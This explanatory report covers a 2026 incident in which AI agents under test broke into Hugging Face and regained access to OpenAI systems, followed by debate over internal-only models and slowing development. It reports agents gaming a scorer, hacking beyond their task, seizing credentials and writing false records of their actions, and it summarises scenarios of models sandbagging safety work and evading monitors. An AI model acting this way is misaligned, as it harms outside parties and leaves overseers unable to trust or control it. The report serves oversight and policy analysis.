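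The agents had also left a way back into OpenAI's systems. On 19 July, agents running a second unreleased model, from the same family as the later GPT-6 Astra, found material that earlier agents had stored in the shared service and used it to regain administrator access to the service. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the known work involving the main research model's family and locked away the weights. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

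### What the agents were after

METR found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how an automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their flags. OpenAI's first account was that the agents broke in to steal test solutions, which METR found was usually a secondary motive.

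The agents were mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent got its flag, so they could have submitted their answers on the first day and passed, and the attack didn't raise their scores.

METR's findings show little sign that the agents wanted freedom or survival. Some agents persuaded others that had little computing budget left to risk their own tasks in experiments that might help the group. Several of these volunteers crashed or ended their own runs. An agent trying above all to preserve itself would have had good reason to refuse.

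The agents did seek access and credentials that their own tasks didn't require, because these might be useful to the group. As the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, agents with a narrow aim gathered resources as a means to it. However, training also helps explain this behavior. OpenAI found that the research model had sometimes earned rewards for probing systems outside its task, and had done so more often as one of its training runs went on.

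Many agents recognised that they were going too far. One described attacking Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. A few called the attack unethical and refused to join. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it sent a potentially destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that simulates the action without carrying it out.

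The agents were less careful about honesty. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined contained false records of what an agent had done. The ones METR found were small, obvious tests of a method for fooling the automatic scorer. Agents rarely tried to deceive people, but in one of the worst examples the investigators found, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a misleading description (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

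METR's conclusions about motives are somewhat uncertain. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not read all of the transcripts themselves, because there were over a thousand and they were very long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, even though it was one of the two models that took part in the attack. They noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught them. OpenAI also limited the investigation to events up to 13 July, so it did not cover the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

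### An unreleased system with outside effects

The research model was a prototype that only a small number of OpenAI staff used. OpenAI never intended to sell it, but had not judged it too dangerous to release. The incident still shows that an unreleased system can affect the outside world. Keeping the model from customers prevented them from misusing it, but did not protect Hugging Face.

The model kept running on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI's reports describe no attempt by the agents to copy its weights out of the company, so this was not exfiltration. OpenAI could therefore stop the agents by ending the test once it knew what they were doing. If the weights had been running on someone else's machines, OpenAI would have needed the owner's help or a court order to stop the agents.

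The incident is strong evidence that a system can get around the technical controls placed on it, but weak evidence that it would want wider deployment. The agents found flaws that OpenAI didn't know about and rebuilt their message board within days of losing it. But they never had to persuade anyone to release them, and they misunderstood the test they were trying to beat.

### Would the normal safeguards have worked?

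OpenAI argues that the safeguards it uses for customers would have detected the behaviour, and that its filters would have flagged the dangerous hacking as unsafe. When it repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also ran some of the July transcripts through a second model, which reviews risky actions before an agent takes them, and found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

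This seems plausible, and METR also thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though it did not investigate the question. But the experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI already knew what to look for when it ran them. Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once. Reducing the 700 attackers a hundredfold would still have left seven, and a single agent found the first way into Hugging Face's data.

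Detection also helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI now monitors its models' written reasoning more widely, and estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But in June an alert reached the staff on duty, and they let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

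A developer also can't leave refusals and filters on while it measures how well a model can hack, so the test's isolation has to contain the model without them. The developer can still monitor the agent, because watching what it does doesn't stop it from trying. OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in this test.

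OpenAI promised changes to both its technology and its procedures:

- It is putting high-risk tests behind two separate layers of network isolation, so that one flaw should no longer be enough to reach the internet.
- It requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.
- After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.
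- It is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.
- It is setting clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

The 30-minute rule addresses the mistake of 27 June most directly, because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure. OpenAI also paused one stage of training for its latest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It added an alignment test that GPT-6 Astra had to pass before staff could use the model internally.

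### Why Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model

Hugging Face needed AI to investigate the attack quickly, because the agents had left more than 17,000 recorded events. Its analysts first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked their requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

The analysts then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own computers. It helped them do in hours what would usually take days, without sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. It says it isn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

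The incident shows a real drawback of restricting strong models, because the defenders had to work with filters and the attacking agents did not. Programmes that give trusted defenders fewer restrictions can solve this, but only for defenders who join in time. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the attack.

GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models at hacking, but it was good enough to analyse an attack by one of them. So defenders may not always need the strongest model, but they do need one that will analyse attacks when asked. Many hospitals and small businesses lack the computers and expertise to run a large model themselves.

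Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, concluded that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret." He has an interest in that view because his company's business depends on openly shared models. The investigation supports part of his claim, since OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers only with Hugging Face's help.

### Could a model copy itself and keep running?

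A model would have to do more than break into a company to keep running outside its developer's control. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) divides this task into four parts: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, getting the model's weights out, installing them on other computers, and maintaining the copy over time.

The institute tested five models on 86 tasks in 20 groups and concluded that none posed a credible threat of copying itself. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent cloud computers and get past simple security to copy weights, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

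Allowing ten tries makes the scores look high. If each try is independent, a model that succeeds only about 7% of the time has an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A model that had to complete every part in turn, without anyone noticing its failures, would do much worse than these scores suggest.

Those models are now far out of date. The agents in the July 2026 incident got past much stronger security than RepliBench's simple set-ups had, and they took over other people's computing resources. They didn't try to install copies of their model there, so the incident doesn't show whether they could have kept one running.

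The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has newer results on breaking into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute built the network, reviewed its design for security and deliberately left no route in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its last attempt, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

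GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which is enough to show that its success was not a fluke. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in twenty. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

The test made the attack easier in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the model's hacking safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still urged organisations to reassess their defences now.

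The missing safeguards are less reassuring for a developer, because it has to test its own models without them. GPT-5.6 Sol helped attack Hugging Face in July but could not break into Zero Energy by itself. Five months later, OpenAI had two models that could do so almost every time, and isolation that would have contained GPT-5.6 Sol may not contain them.

### Later incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic announced that it had found similar cases, in which several models, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during testing. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. These models therefore had less to overcome than OpenAI's agents.

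The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most involved Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports.

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Ten days later, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Companies were searching huge numbers of old test and training records for misbehaviour, and much of what OpenAI found in its own was ordinary cheating, such as looking up answers online, rather than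 break-ins like the one at Hugging Face.

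## Keeping the strongest models for internal use only

OpenAI never planned to sell the research model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face. By November, employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep all their strongest future models for internal use too. This would keep the models from criminals, but they would still be working inside the company, where they could most influence later models.

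### The debate in November 2026

On 24 November, Mills reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The report's sources said these models were far more powerful than anything the companies had released, and that staff had found them difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. An Anthropic mathematician had already shown some of this ability publicly by using an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

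The sources gave two main reasons for concern. First, developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. Second, developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them.

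Some employees thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted to stop training new models. Keeping the models internal was a compromise. The companies could still offer outsiders products for business, science and mathematics without releasing the strongest models.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Neither company said it would stop using a model internally if it thought the model was too dangerous to release.

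The sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't check how badly the models behaved in these tests. But an internal-only policy would extend what both companies already do. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic called Model 2 one of many exploratory versions it never meant to release, so danger wasn't the company's reason for keeping it internal.

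OpenAI's staff also benefited from having its Astra model before the public did. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, calling Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" during that time. Astra made staff so much more productive that they brought some plans forward by six months. By mid-August, OpenAI's research department was getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day worked by a person.

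### How a model can shape its successor

If a company uses a misaligned model to build the next one, the new model may be misaligned too. This could happen in four steps:

1. The company lets the model write training code, generate training data and run experiments, because it works faster than people do.
2. Staff can't check everything the model produces, so they rely on other AI systems to do much of the checking.
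3. The model works against its developers in ways that are hard to notice, such as altering training data or weakening research that might expose it.
4. The company trains a more capable successor on that data and code, and then puts the successor in charge of the research.

After the fourth step, switching off the first model would no longer remove the danger. The company can stop misuse by a customer more easily, because it can close the customer's account.

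The first step is well under way. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview made the company's staff four times as productive on average.

There are also signs that companies don't check internal models well enough. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Even when a company monitors its models, the monitoring can have gaps. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues. A capable model might find similar weaknesses, though it would have to do so without setting off an alarm.

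The last two steps are still predictions. The July incident came closest to them when agents running a second OpenAI model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. The earlier agents had helped a later model but had not changed its aims.

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, describe this kind of loss of control in the first of their two threat scenarios. In it, a company tells an AI system to improve AI research. The system does very well, so the company gives it more computing power and less supervision. Ethics reviews and legal checks slow it down, and whenever it quietly works around one, its results improve and training reinforces the habit. Eventually it routinely seeks access and avoids oversight, and it can pass these tendencies on to the systems it helps build.

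This scenario relies on instrumental convergence, which philosophers dispute, but it also attributes much of the behaviour to training. The claim about training is easier to believe after July, because OpenAI found that its research model had sometimes been rewarded for probing systems outside its task.

Automated research would also leave less time to notice a problem. Stix and colleagues assume that better algorithms normally cut the computing power needed for the same performance to a third each year. In their example, AI raises this threefold yearly improvement to ninefold. The company then makes two years of normal progress in one year (3 × 3), or one year's progress in six months. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles the speed. At triple speed, the yearly improvement would be 27-fold (3 × 3 × 3), and a normal year's progress would take four months.

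### Agent-4 and Agent-5

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, follows this process through several generations of models. In it, an American company called OpenBrain builds systems named Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. Its Chinese rival is called DeepCent.

In the fictional scenario "AI 2027", the company OpenBrain withholds its model Agent-2 early in 2027. It says the model is too dangerous to release, but it mainly wants to use it for research. Chinese spies steal the weights in February. The next model, Agent-3, also stays inside the company, so the safety team puts less effort into preventing misuse and more into checking whether the model has aims of its own. The team can't tell whether training has made Agent-3 more honest or just better at lying.

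By September, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Together they make a normal year's progress in algorithms every week. Training mostly rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at difficult tasks, and its developers could reward honesty only where they could check it. As a result, Agent-4 wants to continue its research and gain influence, and it treats its developers' rules as obstacles.

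Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain will let it design Agent-5 as long as it appears loyal. It therefore does most of its work well but holds back on the few safety projects that might expose it. Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to it. OpenBrain has also put Agent-4 in charge of the company's computer security. Agent-3 checks Agent-4's work but can no longer understand how it thinks.

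OpenBrain's researchers find evidence against Agent-4. When they add random noise to its workings, it gets better at some safety research, as though the noise were interfering with deliberate sabotage. Tools that examine its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover, though these tools sometimes give false alarms. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but the company's leaders worry about losing to China, where DeepCent is only two months behind. The public learns of the problem in October, when someone leaks a memo to the *New York Times*.

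The scenario then has two endings: OpenBrain slows down in one and races on in the other. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the same group as the scenario, summarises the racing ending. Agent-5 is a misaligned superintelligence by December 2027, and company and government leaders defer to it. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030. The post concludes that people would have to intervene before Agent-5 gained that influence.

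*AI 2027* is a story, so it can't show how likely any of this is, and it acknowledges that its account of Agent-4's strategy is a guess about a system more capable than its authors. Much depends on its assumption that Agent-4 could control Agent-5's aims, even though OpenBrain's staff failed to control Agent-4's. If Agent-4 couldn't, Agent-5 might threaten Agent-4 as well as people, and Agent-4 would have a reason to delay building it.

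The story is more convincing about why a company might carry on despite the warning signs. OpenBrain has suggestive but inconclusive evidence, a rival close behind and a system that does most of its research. A real company could easily be in the same position, even with a model much less capable than Agent-4.

### Power in the hands of a few people

A withheld model that did exactly what its users wanted would create another danger, because it would give a few insiders abilities that nobody else had. In one example from Stix and colleagues' second threat scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's newest system. They could use it to manipulate public opinion or break into automated military systems. A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or warn others, but this group would need fewer human accomplices.

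The secrecy that protects a withheld model from thieves would also make abuse of the model harder to notice. A company might let only selected teams or its top executives use it, so fewer people could leak the weights, but fewer could report abuse. Outsiders can often detect a big advance from a company's large chip purchases, but they might miss one that came mainly from better software.

xAI's Grok 3 is a small example of how easily insiders can bias a model. Stix and colleagues cite reports that it was at one point instructed to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, which an xAI engineer seemed to confirm. Because Grok 3 was public, outsiders had a chance to notice its odd answers. They would have had little chance if only xAI's staff could use it.

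Competitors limit what insiders can do, since a company that is a few months ahead won't keep its advantage for long. But a lead of a few months is worth more if AI speeds up research. *Model access for third parties* guesses that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. It suggests that, as a result, the gap between how much AI speeds up insiders' research and how much it speeds up outsiders' might grow from 2-fold to 60-fold. This is speculative, but even if AI only doubled the speed of research, a six-month lead would equal a year of normal progress.

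The same post proposes giving outside safety researchers and auditors access to models as good as those employees use. This would let more people look for problems and use AI to work on solutions, without giving everyone access.

### The case for releasing what the company uses

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that giving access only to selected outsiders is not enough, because full public release does more to show what a model can do and to make society aware of it. Public release also spreads power more widely and lets people use the model for safety research, or to reason and coordinate better. Partly for these reasons, the post opposes delaying public release unless development and internal use slow down too.

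In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes a rule barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, similarly proposes that companies use only publicly released models for their own research.

Patel compares a company that withholds a model from the public but uses it for research to someone who thinks a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with a baby. In his view, anyone who can make a model safe enough to build its successor must already have solved the problems that make it unsafe for the public. If monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, they can't be trusted to catch a group of agents sabotaging the next model.

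This argument is strong when the danger is misalignment, because a company that withholds a model that might deceive people has no good reason to trust it with research. The argument is weaker when the danger is misuse, because a model that follows every instruction would be dangerous in a criminal's hands but could be quite safe with a trustworthy engineer. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because it feared misuse, so using the model internally was consistent with withholding it.

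Patel's rule allows for some of this difference. Companies could take time to add safeguards, and the public version could refuse to help with advanced AI research. Anthropic could have used Mythos internally once the public had Fable, a similar model with more safeguards. But the public would then be testing a different version from the one doing the research. People using Fable might never see how Mythos behaves with access to the company's code and fewer restrictions.

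Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow if nobody intervenes. To release a model, a company has to build filters and an interface, do legal work, and train the model in skills such as designing slides, which are of little use in AI research. All this takes effort away from building the next model. Companies may also fear that the public or the government will turn against them if each new release replaces more workers. But they need money for ever larger training runs, and selling strong models is an obvious way to get it.

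### What a delay can still achieve

The main reason to delay public release is to prevent misuse. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts this argument for the short term but is less sure it holds over the following one to five years, because defenders also learn from using new models. The case for delay may differ between biology and hacking. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against, but a model can refuse to help with them without hindering defenders much. Refusing to help with hacking also hinders people protecting their networks, as Hugging Face found in July.

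A company could give its strongest models to defenders and only ever release weaker ones. The post describes this as possibly the best strategy against misuse in the near to medium term, although it would be expensive and take discipline. If the public suddenly got a much better model, society would be less prepared for it than if public models had improved gradually. The strategy would also work only if defenders used the time well. Project Glasswing gave them a strong model early, but open-source maintainers were still far behind on repairs in November.

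Public release also helps rivals catch up. The post's author thinks this may be the biggest drawback of release, but guesses that the benefits outweigh it. Developers can limit this by blocking requests for help with advanced AI research, which Anthropic has started to do. Such blocks are unlikely to stop rivals from catching up for long, given how soon Moonshot AI matched Claude Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks.

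Withholding a model also lets its developer study it before outsiders use it. According to the post, internal use can indeed reveal something about a model's alignment, but it would be better to start the model on lower-stakes work than on AI research. A company could also test the model in isolation, for example during a fixed waiting period, without selling it or using it to build the next one. This would avoid most of the objections to a wide gap, but the company would give up the research advantage that OpenAI's staff valued so much in Astra. Theft and escape would still be possible, since the model would still exist and the July break-out began in a test.

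Delaying release might also lead a company to slow down development later. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this quite possible and asks people who support a delay for this reason to say so, at least to themselves.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 is the clearest example of a law that covers internal use. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, and to submit quarterly summaries of these assessments. Its public reporting rules don't apply until a developer prepares to release a model. Before releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a developer with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a report on the model's catastrophic risks, how it tested the model and what part outside evaluators played.

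*Beware delaying public deployment* says that New York's RAISE Act has the same public reporting requirements and takes effect at the start of 2027. Charnock and colleagues also list the act among the laws that require private reports to regulators.

Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, a company's report on a model must describe how people have used the model and are expected to use it, including to develop, oversee or test other models.

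Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the code specifies what a company must disclose about internal use. They suggest asking how long models work without human direction, how many of the changes to training code a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to fool its own monitors. Companies could give sensitive details to regulators and publish only a summary.

Quarterly reports may also be too slow. A company moving at double speed would make six months of normal progress between reports, and one moving at the speed of the fictional Agent-4 would make about 13 years' worth.

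Other laws might cover internal use, depending on what "deploy" means. Stix and colleagues found three kinds of wording in the more than 20 laws and bills they reviewed:

- Three federal bills and one from Vermont explicitly counted a company that runs an AI system for itself as a deployer. All four were only proposals.
- Several state laws and bills defined deploying simply as using a system. Colorado's AI Act, which legislators did pass, was one of these, but it concerned only "high-risk" systems.
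- The EU's AI Act covers "putting into service" as well as selling, and this includes supplying a system for one's own use in the EU. A Texas bill similarly defined "deploy" as "put into effect or commercialize".

The European wording could cover a model that a company never sells, but the phrase "in the Union" may exclude an American company that uses the model only in the United States. Stix and colleagues present these as possible readings and don't recommend stretching the laws to cover such models.

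The definition of deployment can determine who learns about a dangerous model. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but the agreement counts only external deployment. The British government is therefore still uninformed in May 2027, months after OpenBrain withheld Agent-2. It gets useful information and limited access to Agent-3 only in August, when the White House shares both with close allies.

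American law is stricter about some other products not yet on general sale. Stix and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer that wants to test-market a new chemical. It must first show the Environmental Protection Agency that the trial won't create an unreasonable risk, then stay within the quantity and number of people it declared. SB 53 requires AI developers to report on their internal use of a model, but they don't need anyone's permission to begin.

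## Anthropic's training delay and the move to slowing development

A dangerous model can do harm during testing or while its developer uses it internally, so withholding the finished model may be too late. In the second half of 2026, senior people at the leading AI companies began calling for limits on how fast anyone builds new models. In November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed a training run, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project calculated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

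### The staff letter and Amodei's September essay

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people learn to understand or control it. They argued that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing AI.

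The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) names some of the letter's signatories, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The most common criticism was that these people were asking the government to stop work they could stop themselves. Other critics suspected the leading companies of wanting rules that would keep newcomers out. Defenders replied that the letter asked only for preparations, and that no company could do what it asked by itself.

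Amodei could delay Anthropic's work, so the first criticism applies to him more than to most of the staff who signed. But one company's delay would not have produced the tools the signatories asked for, such as ways to check whether a foreign developer has slowed down. The letter's warning about automation also has some support. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research.

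In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay with a similar message. According to Mowshowitz's paraphrase in *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki expects AI to begin improving itself within a few years and thinks nobody is ready for the consequences. He wrote that OpenAI would unilaterally hold back from building larger models if necessary, but that international coordination was also needed.

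In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. He believed AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet's computing and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

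Amodei thought the 2023 proposals for a pause had made little sense because developers couldn't have used the time well. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act for long by themselves, so studying them for signs of misalignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

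His plan had three parts. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first part and has since begun working with outside evaluators.

### Pachocki's proposed limits

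On 22 November, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposed a way to measure how far each company has got. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. Pachocki wants companies to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". No company would train a model beyond the first limit until researchers had reached a specific safety milestone, such as finding a replacement for today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

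OpenAI published its own perplexity figures for the first time. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that they fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest models. These are logarithms, since perplexity itself can't be lower than 1. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, but he didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

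Companies would need to calculate the figures the same way. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's. Each piece is then easier to predict, which makes Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than they are. OpenAI employees replied that companies could easily adjust for this.

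Cheating would be harder to prevent. A company could deliberately make a model worse at predicting the test text without making it much less useful. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Outside auditors would probably notice that trick, but they would have to read the company's training code and examine its data to catch subtler ones.

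The limits would also leave companies free to improve a model after pre-training. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that when the perplexity of the underlying pre-trained model stayed the same, open-weight models still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models did overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure the result applies to those models, especially if companies put all their effort into the methods that remained legal.

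Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as one part of a wider agreement. They would also restrict research into better training methods, because companies could otherwise save up their discoveries and use them all once the limit was lifted.

### What Anthropic did alone

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, announced three steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily:

- It delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
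- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research to make later models more capable.

The release pause is withholding in the usual sense, while the other two steps are attempts to slow development. Anthropic wanted the six-week delay mainly to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of its models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. It lets Anthropic improve its security before it has a more valuable model to protect.

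Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The UK AI Security Institute found a gap of about five months in attacks on simulated networks, which suggests that Chinese models may be even closer in some areas.

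Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might have finished pre-training one set of models and might now be using its chips for post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody at Anthropic would probably expose a fake pause. The new evaluators could settle the question by comparing the company's earlier training schedule with how it used its chips in November and December.

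Investors don't seem to have expected the delay to cause a large loss. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading that day. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise makes the delay a weaker signal of danger than a delay that visibly cost the company billions would have been.

### Why six weeks gains only a few days

The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but still considers the training delay less important than a 14-day waiting period, provided Anthropic keeps it up for long enough.

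The main reason is that Anthropic's research continues while the new run is on hold. The company's staff can keep improving older models through post-training and look for better training methods. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pre-trained models into an AI system that can fully automate AI research.

The delayed run can also make up some of the lost time once it starts. Suppose it would have taken 12 weeks, and better methods halve the computing power needed every eight months, as in the estimate by Ho and colleagues that Carlsmith used. After a six-week delay spent on research, the company could reach the same level in about ten and a half weeks, recovering almost a week and a half. If AI had sped up research so much that the halving took only two months, the run would take about seven and a half weeks, and the company would recover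 four and a half.

This calculation is much simpler than the AI Futures Project's model, but it shows why pausing one run becomes less effective as research gets faster. Larsen and colleagues call the stored-up progress an "overhang". It can also benefit other developers if someone steals the unused methods.

If the estimate of two to three days is right, Anthropic can't have lost much of its technical lead to the delay either. It could still lose sales if its next product comes out later. Amodei's description of the delay as very substantial therefore fits its effect on the commercial race better than its effect on the development of dangerous capabilities.

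### How waiting periods work

Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model in research to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. He wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better successor without people being involved or understanding what it does. He doesn't want to ban all use of AI in AI development. Companies have used it for years to filter training data and make their chips run more efficiently.

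During the wait, the company and its evaluators could check the model for signs of misalignment before it could influence its successor. Unlike Patel's 90-day rule, Amodei's doesn't require the company to release the model publicly first.

Lifland reports the expected effect on two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is as good at AI research as the best humans and can fully automate it. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) can automate nearly all white-collar work. The estimates are medians, and the possible results vary widely around them:

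| Measure | Assumption | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Other research continues | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | The company keeps it up throughout the period when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development | About 2 weeks for SAR and 4 weeks for TED-AI |
| 60–90-day waiting period | It starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | About 2 months for SAR and 3.5–5 months for TED-AI |

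Research continues during a waiting period because staff can still use the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research one and a half times as fast. In a 14-day wait, the company does work that would have taken just over nine days with the new model, so it loses almost five days. If the new model would triple the speed of research, the company loses more than nine days. These delays add up over successive models, and they grow as companies depend more on AI for their research.

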